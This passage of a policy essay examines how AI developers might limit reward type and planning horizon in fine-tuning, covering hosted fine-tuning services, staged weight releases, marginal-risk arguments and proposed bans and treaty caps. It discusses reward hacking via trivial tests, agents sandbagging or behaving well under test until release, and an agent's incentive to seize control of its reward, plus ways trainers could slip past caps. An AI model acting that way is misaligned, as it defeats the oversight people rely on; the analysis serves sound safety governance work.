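Even OpenAI cannot tell where a customer's reference answers came from. A grader that compares each step with a reference looks like process-based reward, but the customer may have chosen that reference because earlier attempts using it succeeded. In the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the hack returned in much the same way when the overseer's approval depended on the final decision.

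Thinking Machines can decode and read the tokens, so it could notice a customer training a model to attack computer networks. But an ordinary programming task would look harmless, and the company could not tell from the text whether the customer had scored each step or only the final result.

### Two rewards, one set of numbers

Suppose two companies train the same model to write tests for a program and then the program itself. Company A has a reviewer score each step without running any code. Company B runs the finished program and scores both steps by the share of hidden tests the program passes. Both companies collect two attempts and subtract the average score from each score to get the advantages.

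| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: reviewer's marks for the two steps | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| B: share of hidden tests passed | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Advantage A sends for every token | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Advantage B sends for every token | +0.2 | −0.2 |

The host receives identical data from A and B and makes identical changes to the weights. The same match can occur with any figures, not just the round ones used here. A reviewer could have produced any advantage A_t that a customer sends for step t by giving that step a mark of A_t + b, where b is the average mark. So the host cannot prove from the numbers that a customer used outcome-based reward.

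The two companies would send different advantages when the model finds a shortcut. In the two-step hack described earlier, a reviewer gives the varied tests 0.10 and the repeated trivial test 0.09. For the test-writing step, Company A would send an advantage of +0.005 for the varied tests and −0.005 for the trivial one. If Company B used the full return, 0.90 for the honest attempt and 1.09 for the hack, it would send −0.095 for the honest attempt and +0.095 for the hack, and training would favour the trivial tests.

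A host that read the tests might find B's numbers odd, which would be a reason to ask questions. The mismatch wouldn't prove anything, because a careless reviewer could also have preferred the short, repetitive tests.

Customers restricted to supervised fine-tuning can still, in effect, reward outcomes by submitting only the model's successful attempts as examples. According to the Future of Life Institute, in late 2025 Anthropic offered supervised fine-tuning only for the older Claude 3 Haiku, while Google offered it for models up to Gemini 2.5 Pro. These services give customers less control than Tinker does, but the provider cannot tell from the examples alone how the customer selected them.

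### Running graders and environments on the host

The host can enforce a limit on reward type only if it controls or observes how the reward is calculated. It could run every grader itself and approve only those that judge a step on its merits. To enforce a limit on horizon, it also needs to run the environment, or at least record when each step happens.

The host could require the customer to submit the reward for each step before the next step runs, so that the reward cannot depend directly on what happens later in the episode. Tinker doesn't require this. The rule would block only the easiest way around a horizon limit, because a customer could still run the task elsewhere first and use the results to decide how to reward each step.

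A host that runs the environment could instead make some finished tasks fail at random. Under real step-by-step approval, the average advantage for early steps would be the same whether or not the host had forced a failure. If early steps received lower advantages in the episodes with forced failures, the outcome must be affecting their reward. The test wastes some of the customer's training, and the host would need enough episodes to distinguish a real difference from chance.

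Legitimate customers would lose confidentiality first. A hospital or a trading firm may be unable to move its records or simulator to another company's servers. Tinker appeals to customers partly because it lets them keep their training loop. Restrictions like OpenAI's also rule out graders that need a long software build or a live database.

A ban on outcome-based reward would defeat the purpose of some customers' training. For example, the natural way to score a forecast is to wait for the event. But a forecast is only one action, and the model usually can't influence the result. A host could reasonably allow outcome-based reward for tasks like this while forbidding it for long sequences of actions.

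Provider-run graders also do not prevent reward hacking. OpenAI warns that a model can learn to exploit its grader and recommends comparing the grader's scores with those of human experts. A host that approves a grader's wording would need to repeat this comparison during training, because a weakness may become apparent only after the model has learned to exploit it.

### Capping episode length and spending

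Hosts can measure tokens and computing time without reading the reward function, so they can easily cap the length of each submitted sequence, but this doesn't reliably cap the horizon. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai split the records of long tasks into compacted segments so that the model could learn from long-running work. Each segment can be short while the reward still depends on the whole task. To cap the horizon, the host would have to define an episode as everything that can affect a reward, which again requires knowing where the reward came from.

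A cap on total training is more dependable. When a developer publishes weights, the budget B in a release rule is a guess about how much outsiders will spend on further training, but the provider of a hosted service can set B itself. The invented model in the earlier sections was forecast to reach ten-hour tasks with about $21 million of further training, so a rule might require the developer to withhold its weights. The developer could still offer hosted fine-tuning with a cap of $1 million, where the forecast was four-hour tasks.

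The cap has to apply to the weights, not to each customer's account. Thinking Machines Lab's *Manage Checkpoints* describes how customers can save a partly trained model, resume training later, and publish it for other Tinker users to load. If ten customers each spent $1 million in turn on the same model, the total would be $10 million and the forecast would be eight hours. The host should therefore add up all the training a set of weights has received since it left the developer. It should count computation as well as dollars, because otherwise a price cut would allow more training under the same cap.

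A low cap on training would mostly hurt companies with difficult but harmless tasks. It also cannot account for work done elsewhere, such as a stronger agent's recorded attempts, which can make a small amount of training on the host much more effective.

### Testing tuned models and checking customers

A provider could extend OpenAI's check of tuned models to cover planning. Alongside the 13 categories, the provider could measure how long a task the tuned model can complete and compare the result with the model's score before tuning. The provider would block any model that crossed the threshold, whichever reward produced it. This suits Tinker's design because the provider doesn't need to know the customer's code.

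Testing every tuned model for reward-seeking would be too expensive, because Højmark and colleagues' method needs several fine-tuned copies for each measurement. A host could reserve that method for the largest fine-tuning jobs and use a cheaper long-task test for the rest. Customers would wait longer for their models, and some would fail the long-task test only because they had trained a very good coding agent.

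A test at the end of training comes too late for part of the risk, because in Tinker's design the customer uses the model throughout training, scoring its attempts. The host would therefore need to test at intervals and stop any run approaching the threshold. Similarly, when a customer paused a job, OpenAI saved a snapshot and put it through the normal safety screening before the customer could use it.

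Identity checks would make it harder for a customer to get around spending caps by opening several accounts. They would also let the host ask a large customer to keep its reward code and logs, so that an auditor could recompute the advantages and compare them with those the customer sent. Accurate logs would answer the question left open by the two-company example. But students and small firms would face extra paperwork, and researchers in some countries might not qualify.

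Tinker currently requires much less of its customers. In December 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* announced that the waiting list had ended and that anyone could sign up. The company's *Service Terms of Use* allow it to monitor customers but do not require it to, and their list of forbidden conduct does not limit reward or horizon. The company's *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers downloaded weights, forbids uses such as cyberattacks and biological weapons but has no rule on training objectives.

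Identity checks do little to stop the most likely breach of a training-objective limit, in which a respectable company rewards a model for results because it wants a better product. Preventing this would take a clear rule and a real prospect of an audit.

All these measures depend on the tuned weights staying with the host. Tinker lets customers download models they have trained, which makes sense when the starting weights are already public. Under its terms, customers may not download Thinking Machines' own models unless the company agrees in writing. A developer that relied on hosted fine-tuning to preserve a training limit would have to keep that restriction permanently, since anyone with an exported model can train it further with any reward.

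### Opening access in stages

Developers often describe hosted fine-tuning as a step towards open weights. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published on 31 July 2026, Thinking Machines proposes offering inference first to a limited group and then for monitored general use, followed by fine-tuning through a service such as Tinker, and eventually publishing the weights.

Different groups would get different access along the way. People who defend computer systems would get the model early so they could find and fix weaknesses, and some could fine-tune it into defensive tools. Approved safety researchers could examine its internal workings. The public would get monitored access before the weights were released, so the company could see how people misuse the model while it could still respond.

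The company argues that hosted fine-tuning offers most of the benefits of openness while letting the provider monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access. It sells such a service, so it has an interest in this conclusion. A hosted provider can indeed revoke access and monitor for harmful content, but Tinker's design lets the company see little of the reward.

Thinking Machines says that the stages are "not a fixed sequence" and need not end in open weights. It also says it has yet to decide what evidence should justify the next stage, how to treat uncertainty, which changes should halt progress, and how to measure whether society is ready. It has promised a fuller framework with stop conditions. Until that framework exists, two people could look at the same results and disagree about whether the company had followed its plan.

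The company applied the approach to its next model on 5 November. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced that the model was available on Tinker with closed weights, including for fine-tuning, and that the company intended to publish the weights a week later, after external safety testing. A week is long enough to finish tests already under way, but hardly long enough for customers to learn how to train a new model, carry out ambitious runs and have someone examine the results.

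### Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a much more restricted release. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to prepare their defences. Thinking Machines cites this as an example of early inference access.

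Partners could therefore give the model long tasks but could not choose what its training rewarded. Anthropic could learn from their experience how the finished model behaves over many hours of work, which matters for a limit on horizon, but not how the model would change if someone else trained it with reinforcement learning.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 with a much shorter schedule. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company delayed the weights by two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safety controls. Subscribers could use the hosted service in the meantime, but Z.ai kept the sensitive attack features for vetted security partners. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters he knew of no earlier case in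 which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

The announced schedule did not let outsiders retrain the model during those two weeks, so the delay gave Z.ai no evidence from outside trainers about reward type or training horizon. Axios reports that Z.ai also acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

### What a stage can reveal

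The table shows what a developer could learn at each stage about what further training would produce.

| Stage | Evidence about reward and horizon | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Inference for vetted partners | How the finished model behaves on long tasks | The effect of any further training |
| Monitored public inference | Rarer failures, from many more uses | The effect of any further training |
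| Hosted fine-tuning, customer's reward | How capable customers' tuned models become | Which rewards and horizons caused the change |
| Hosted fine-tuning, provider's grader | How capability changes with a known reward and horizon | The effect of training that the service doesn't allow |
| Approved researchers who can retrain freely | The results of deliberate attempts to build a stronger agent | What better-funded trainers could achieve |

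Running a model for millions of users can reveal unusual behaviour, but it measures only R(W, 0), the capability with no further training. Hosted fine-tuning produces evidence at larger training budgets, although each result is still a lower bound, and most customers train for narrow jobs rather than trying to build the strongest planner. To learn about long-term planning, a developer would have to recruit teams to train the model for it in isolated environments, as in the worst-case test described earlier.

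The developer would also need permission to examine the results. Thinking Machines' terms let the company review customers' content for safety purposes, but limit its use of that content to providing the service and complying with the law. It is unclear whether this would let the company run capability tests on a customer's tuned model and use the scores to decide about a public release. A developer could settle this by making such tests a condition of early fine-tuning access.

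### If the weights always come out

Staged release can keep dangerous models from being published only if the developer is willing to stop a release because of what a stage reveals. Suppose a hundred models go through staged release, ten are dangerous enough to withhold, and the stages expose six of those ten. A developer that withholds those six publishes four dangerous models, while one whose schedule always ends in open weights publishes all ten after a short delay.

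The extra time still has some value. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 alongside a public record of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek. If maintainers fix a flaw during the delay, it stays fixed after the weights come out. Defenders have no equivalent fix against long-term planning agents, but they could use the time to improve monitoring or restrict what unknown agents can do on their systems.

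A developer can also use the time to change the weights, for instance by strengthening refusals, but outsiders can usually undo such changes with a little fine-tuning.

A stage that is guaranteed to end with the weights being released delays the developer's loss of control over reward and horizon by the length of the stage, which is two weeks for GLM-5.3 and a planned one week for Inkling 2 Small. For the stage to affect whether the weights are released, the developer would have to state before it begins which test results would keep them private, and keep them private by default if the tests were late or inconclusive.

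## Does a release add risk if similar weights are already public?

When a regulator asks a developer to withhold its weights or delay releasing them, the developer can reply that anyone can already download a similar model. This marginal-risk argument holds that a release matters only for the risk it adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. OpenAI and Thinking Machines have used it to justify publishing weights. Whether it succeeds depends on what the developer compares the new model with, and the obvious comparison is often wrong for a model trained under a limit.

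### Origins in 2024

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out the framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* because people arguing about open models were often measuring different things. One researcher would find that an open model gave accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and another would answer that the same information was already on the internet. An analyst using the framework first names the threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst next looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how defences could adapt, and states the remaining assumptions.

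Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies and found the analysis incomplete in six. Their own preliminary analysis found low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, but considerable risk from fake sexual images of real people, which open image models had made much easier to produce. The result on software flaws applies to early 2024, long before an open model like GLM-5.3 could develop working attacks.

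Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not compare a release's benefits with its risks and cannot cover unforeseen harms. They also leave out AI takeover, which they call speculative, although loss of control is the main concern behind limits on training objectives.

The US government adopted the idea in July 2024 in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report to the president by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. The report counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It must also be greater than the risk from other technology, including smaller AI models. Finally, it must come from future open models and add to the risk from models already released.

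NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at the time, but did not rule out restrictions later. It recommended monitoring, including tracking how long open models take to match closed ones. It also wrote that its approach did not imply that the existence of equally unsafe systems makes it "wise to distribute an unsafe open model". It foresaw that the evidence for a restriction might appear only after somebody had released a model with the dangerous capability.

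### How the baseline changes the answer

Let A be the models and tools that people could use without the release, W the new weights, and H the expected harm in a year. Then

M = H(A with W) − H(A),

where M is the marginal risk. Choosing a baseline means choosing A. In this invented example, attackers use whichever tool helps them most, and the new model would lead to 50 units of harm a year.

| Baseline A | Harm without the release | Harm with it | Marginal risk M |
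|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines and older software | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| The same, plus closed models with safeguards | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| The same, plus existing open models | 47 | 50 | 3 |

The last row is the right one for a developer who wants to know what its own decision would change, but it does not show that either 47 or 50 units is acceptable.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. It also warns about using a baseline that includes models competitors are only expected to build, since each company might then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

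The assumption that attackers always use the best tool may understate M. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that attackers may not know about the riskier model, may find it hard to switch, or may do more harm with both models than with either alone. In any of these cases, a second model adds risk even if it is no more capable than the first.

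The risk of an accident depends on how many people run a model as well as on how capable it is. Suppose people run 1,000 unsupervised long-horizon agents in a year, and each has an independent one in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 1%. A new model that is no more capable but easier to use might lead people to run another 200 agents, which would raise the chance to about 1.2%. If the new model only replaced equally risky agents, the chance would stay the same.

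Some researchers doubt that marginal risk applies to loss of control. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends using marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for new ones, such as rogue AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that loss of control has no baseline without AI. All of the risk is therefore marginal when the comparison is a world without AI. But other people's agents now exist, so a developer can still ask how much its release adds to the danger from those agents.

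### The case for releasing gpt-oss and Inkling

Wallace and colleagues gave "differential harm" more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do so little once open weights are out. Fine-tuned gpt-oss was weaker overall than o3 and only slightly ahead of other open models in biology, so they concluded that releasing it might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

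The comparisons with open models and with o3 probably err in opposite directions. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but not its open rivals, so, as they acknowledge, they underestimated what people could already do with those rivals and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. For the o3 comparison, they used a version that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker could get by tricking the public model or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. The public o3 had safeguards, so this baseline may have made the added risk look too small.

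Thinking Machines compared Inkling and Inkling-Small mainly with existing open models. It concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk, partly because people could already download models at least as strong in the dangerous domains and defenders were already dealing with them. The company called the finding that such models were already available "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, ease of customisation or accessibility would make harmful capability easier to use.

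Thinking Machines expects to need a different approach as its models near the frontier. OpenAI could also rely on a fixed standard, because o3 was below its High threshold in both domains tested. Without a fixed standard, a developer could keep justifying releases by pointing to the latest model someone else had published, however dangerous that model was.

### How far open models trail closed ones

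The capability gap between the best open and closed models shows how much risk a release could add. If the gap is small, even publishing a frontier model's weights adds little risk. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a detailed comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026.

AISI gave models 70 separate hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks, including one where an attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. In AISI's tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

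The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's general ability level with that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests. Its *Open-weight models* gives a newer estimate, from October, for hacking alone.

| Measure | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
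|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| General ability, CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Separate hacking tasks, AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Long simulated attacks, AISI | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking ability, Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

All of these lags are below or near the bottom of the range of six months to a year in the older Epoch AI estimate that Zhang cites. In AISI's tests, the lag is longest on tasks that require sustained planning, the ability that a training-objective limit restricts. AISI treats that result as weaker evidence because it used only a few simulated networks. AISI also cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or planning ability.

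Open models can trail closed ones by only a few months and still be much less capable. Epoch AI's average lag of four months corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) also distinguishes the lag in time from the difference in capability, using another index. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

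All these figures measure past lags, but a developer deciding whether to publish a frontier model needs to know how long open models will take to match it, and nobody can measure that in advance. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The evaluators also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the lags are little help in estimating what further training could achieve.

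### How small steps add up

The main objection to the marginal-risk argument is that each release raises the baseline for the next one. Suppose the best open model can handle four-hour tasks after further training, and a rule permits any release that is at most 10% better than the best public model. Each release that improves on the best public model would then raise the limit for the next one.

| Release | Task length | Above the previous model | Above the starting model |
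|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.4 hours | 10% | 10% |
| Fifth | 6.4 hours | 10% | 61% |
| Ninth | 9.4 hours | 10% | 136% |
| Tenth | 10.4 hours | 10% | 159% |

Even if every developer obeys the rule, the tenth release passes the ten-hour threshold used in the earlier examples. If the industry publishes one such model a month, this takes ten months. The rule also does little to slow a single company, because a developer that could not publish a model 30% better could publish three models in a row, each 10% better than the last.

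*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparing each open release with the previous one a "slippery slope". Some company policies worsen this problem. For example, Meta's 2025 framework, which Williams and colleagues quote, puts a model in the critical category only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Once two similar models are public, neither meets that test, because the other could be used instead.

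A commenter on the essay *Marginal risk is BS* shows how small a marginal risk can be when the total risk is terrible. In the example, several companies each have an 80% chance of building an AI able to kill everyone, and the first to build one has a 10% chance of having made it safe. With two companies, the chance of catastrophe is 86.4%. A third raises it to 89.28%, so that company could truthfully say it added less than three percentage points.

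If rivals will publish anyway, a company that holds back gives up the benefits of release and leaves the total almost unchanged. This is a fair defence of one company's decision, but it does not apply to a rule that binds everyone, because a regulator has to compare the world with all ten releases to the world with none. In the example, that means comparing 10.4 hours with four.

### Budgets, fixed baselines and reviews

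A regulator could set a cumulative budget for the whole industry. *Marginal risk is BS* mentions a limit on how fast a developer may add risk, though its author had not seen anybody propose one. If all open releases together could raise the best public task length by at most 50% a year, that length could grow from four hours to six in the first year and nine in the second, and pass ten hours early in the third. That is much better than ten months, but a budget that renews every year only delays the outcome. It also rewards whoever publishes first, and it fails if developers in other countries ignore it.

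With a fixed baseline, the regulator compares every release with the same starting point. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes one such baseline, the technology of about 2023, and contrasts it with a baseline that includes the riskiest AI models already available. This second baseline moves as riskier models are released, so each new model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The paper recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it gets too high.

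A fixed baseline has the opposite weakness. Once somebody has published a model that handles 9.4-hour tasks, a second model of the same ability still counts as 136% above the baseline, although withholding it would prevent very little. Developers who obey the rule would be at a disadvantage because another developer broke it.

The two baselines can work together. A fixed threshold on reachable capability would decide whether a developer may publish. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold could ask the regulator for an exception, but only if weights at least as capable were already public, so exceptions would never raise the baseline. One careless publisher would still set the level for everybody else, a danger that Williams and colleagues call a race to the bottom. Extra copies of an equally capable agent could also cause more accidents.

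A 10% allowance would be hard to apply in any case. In the earlier testing example, the eight-hour forecast had a range of 6.4 to 10.4 hours, so a developer could not have shown that its model was within 10% of any given figure.

Periodic review is the remaining option. Tse and colleagues argue that a comparison made at release doesn't settle how much harm a model could do later, because other people may fine-tune it. They propose explicit triggers for repeating the comparison. Published weights can't be recalled, but if a review found that the total had grown faster than expected, the regulator could lower the threshold for the next model or spend more on defences. Reviews would need a fixed baseline too, or they would miss the same gradual increase.

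### What this means for a training limit

People can already download capable long-horizon agents such as GLM-5.3, so someone who wants an agent that can plan has little reason to start with a model whose developer limited that ability. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, whose weights are also public, completed AISI's simulated 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The evaluators had given it initial access to a deliberately vulnerable network, so the result doesn't show that it could break into a well-defended company.

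A model trained under a limit on reward type or horizon therefore often adds little risk from agents. But the same reasoning weakens the case for the limit. Take the last row of the first table, where existing open models already lead to 47 units of harm. Suppose the new model would raise the total to 50 if its developer trained it without a limit, and to 48 with one. Then

M(unlimited) = M(limited) + P, or 3 = 1 + 2,

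where P is the harm that the limit prevents after release. If neither quantity on the right is negative, neither can be larger than M(unlimited). A developer cannot argue that publishing an unrestricted agent would be harmless because such agents are everywhere, and also claim that its training limit does a great deal to protect the public from released weights. (The limit may still prevent accidents inside the company, where the argument about other people's weights doesn't apply.)

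The result changes if many developers accept the limit. If no unrestricted agents were public and the baseline were 30 units instead of 47, publishing the first one would add 20 units of harm. The limit would then prevent most of that, as long as outsiders could not cheaply undo it. Existing weights will stay public, so a limit adopted now can only affect abilities beyond what people can already download. NTIA similarly expected restrictions on weights to work best for models not yet widely released.

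### When a limited model still adds risk

A limited model will usually score below existing open agents on long tasks, which makes its release look harmless. The comparison that matters is between what further training could make of each model. For an outsider with budget B, the difference is

D(B) = R(W, B) − the highest R(V, B) among all public weights V.

A stronger base model can make D positive even when the released model scores far lower. The table compares the limited model from the earlier examples, which could handle 30-minute tasks at release, with a hypothetical open agent that improves more slowly because it has already had extensive reinforcement learning.

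| Spent on further training | Limited model | Best open agent | Difference D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 hours | 5 hours | −4.5 hours |
| $1 million | 4 hours | 6 hours | −2 hours |
| $10 million | 8 hours | 7 hours | +1 hour |
| $100 million | 16 hours | 8 hours | +8 hours |

A developer that compared only the released models would conclude that its model was ten times weaker than the open agent and publish it. But an outsider with $10 million would get further by starting from the developer's model. This assumes that the open agent improves slowly with further training, which may not hold, as GLM-5.3 shows. So the developer has to train the open agent further as well as its own model.

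A release can also add risk by making retraining cheaper, even if it does not raise the highest achievable capability. Suppose an outsider needs $5 million to turn the best existing open model into a ten-hour agent, but only $500,000 with the new one. A company with $10 million gains little because it could already build the agent, but a group with $1 million can now build one too. The saving might come from a smaller model that needs less hardware, or from training software and practice tasks published with the weights. A developer that tests only at the largest budget would miss the risk from groups with less money.

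Running costs matter in a similar way. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far, but a user could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

The marginal-risk argument is weakest when the released model is more capable than every open model, as it would be if a frontier company published a limited version of its best model. Outsiders could then add long-horizon training to a better base model than any they could download before. If that raised expected harm by 20 units a year, and other open models would have matched the release in six months anyway, the release would add about 10 units.

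This calculation probably understates the harm, because rivals can study the new weights and build on them, which may also make later open models arrive sooner. The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* lists helping outside researchers advance general capabilities as a probable downside of open weights.

A developer that wants an exception because similar weights are public should therefore have to show that D is zero or less at every budget the release rule covers. In the earlier example, testing one model at three budgets cost $1.11 million. Testing the strongest competing open model the same way would roughly double that cost.

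## Which laws and proposals already tie training to release?

An exception of this kind needs a regulator with authority over both how developers train models and what they publish. None of the European and American laws discussed here restricts reward type or training horizon, though some count fine-tuning or attach duties to a release. Three proposals from researchers come closer, and the oldest would ban the agents that a training-objective limit is meant to prevent.

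### A ban on building long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt and three colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, focus on agents that use reinforcement learning to plan over a long horizon far more effectively than humans. They argue that if such an agent aims to maximise reward, and people may at some point withhold it, the agent has a strong incentive to remove those people from the process. They extend the argument to long-term planning agents in general. They conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable ones, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

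The lead researcher, Michael Cohen, explained the reasoning in a September 2024 podcast by the Center for AI Policy. The paper defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Cohen's simplest argument has two premises: a very advanced reinforcement learner will probably be good at maximising reward, and truly maximising expected reward requires eliminating threats to it. The more careful version also assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do and acts rationally when uncertain. It further assumes that the agent treats tampering with the source of its reward as a possible way to get more, can experiment with this with little to lose, and has some way of taking control that would work.

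Cohen and colleagues think testing is unlikely to reveal these tendencies. To see whether an agent would escape human control, a tester has to give it what looks like a chance to escape. Offering a real chance is dangerous, and an agent that recognises a fake one has a reason to behave well until release. Cohen warned that researchers could spend years showing that fake chances fool the best current agents, and that none of those results would be relevant to the first agent able to recognise them.

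This objection weakens tests of disposition, such as Højmark and colleagues' measure of reward-seeking, more than it weakens tests of task length. An agent can lower its measured task length by failing on purpose, but training that rewards finished tasks discourages this. That training doesn't give the agent a comparable reason to reveal what it would do when unobserved.

A ban that does not rely on tests needs some other way to identify dangerous systems. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) quotes Cohen and colleagues, who consider systems dangerously capable if developers train them "with enough resources to potentially exhibit those dangerous capabilities". Osogami notes that training compute is the only specific criterion they suggest, and they don't say how much is enough. In the podcast, Cohen called compute a crude measure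 and left the threshold uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

The proposal restricts both reward and horizon, at least in outline. Cohen would let developers build systems that only imitate people, however well they do it. He has also designed a reinforcement learner with a short horizon, which he calls Boxed Myopic AI. The agent talks to a person in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward within the current episode. When the person presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, so nothing the agent causes outside can affect its reward.

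The exemption for imitators creates a problem once weights are public. Cohen acknowledged that somebody might retrain an imitator toward another objective and unlock superhuman abilities, though he was unsure how easy this would be. A base model is such an imitator. Its developer could train it within the rules and publish it, and an outsider could then retrain it with a long-horizon reward.

Whether the proposal prevents this depends on what counts as a resource, and the abstract refers only to "the resources required to build them". If this means chips and computing time, a developer may publish a powerful base model, and regulators must then find each person who turns it into a banned agent. If it also includes pretrained models, the controls apply to publishing them.

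The second reading fits the argument better, because anyone who starts from a pretrained model avoids most of the cost of building an agent. It would also cover much more than the ban, since regulators would have to control base models that do no planning themselves. Cohen's remarks on open models also support this reading. He said that developers should not publish a model that carries a substantial risk of critical harm, and that researchers could study it in a contained setting instead. He compared publishing such a model for research to releasing pathogens into the wild to study them.

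### A treaty with its own cap on post-training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of human extinction from AI. The treaty would delay AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades, until developers can build it safely. The full draft (2025) sets three limits on training compute, which the researchers call guesses that need further study.

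| Limit | Operations | What the draft requires |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ | No training run may exceed it |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ | No further training run on an existing model may exceed it |
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² | Above it, a run needs advance approval and may use only approved techniques |

The first limit is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit, many with open weights. According to the draft, governments cannot stop people from using those weights but can stop large modifications, which the separate cap is meant to do. Any training of a model that predates the treaty counts as post-training.

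The draft's rules for training runs above 10²² operations could also enforce a limit on reward type or horizon. A developer would have to submit all its training code and data before starting. American and Chinese inspectors on site would check that the code used only techniques on a whitelist kept by the treaty's technical body. That body would decide what goes on the list and could exclude outcome-based reward over long episodes. Unlike a host such as Tinker, inspectors with the full code could see the grader and how credit passes between steps. The technical body could also authorise larger runs for safety evaluations, similar to the exception a worst-case test would need.

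Below 10²² operations, nobody has to approve or report anything, and a good deal of reinforcement learning fits under that line. Take gpt-oss-120b, which uses about 5.1 billion parameters for each token. Generating a token takes roughly 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes another 6, so each token costs about 4.1 × 10¹⁰ operations. Suppose an outsider runs 51,200 attempts, as many as Samyani and Jozdien did with the smaller gpt-oss model, and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long. The total is

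51,200 × 10,000 × 4.1 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations.

This figure leaves out the extra computation needed to process long texts, but it is nearly 500 times below the Monitored Threshold. The draft justifies that threshold on the grounds that models trained with 10²² operations have so far appeared harmless. Those are small models trained from scratch, so they give no evidence about using 10²² operations for reinforcement learning on a strong base model, which could have a very different result.

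The treaty would enforce its limits by requiring any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. By the draft's calculation, 16 H100s, used efficiently, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, which it describes as somewhat impractical for a secret project. By the same arithmetic, they would reach the post-training cap of 10²³ in 73 days, so an outsider could break the cap that protects existing weights using hardware that the treaty leaves unmonitored.

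In practice, it would take longer, because generating attempts uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training. Memory would also be a constraint for the largest models. Sixteen H100s hold 1,280 gigabytes, which is too little for the uncompressed weights of GLM-5.3 but more than enough for a model the size of gpt-oss-120b.

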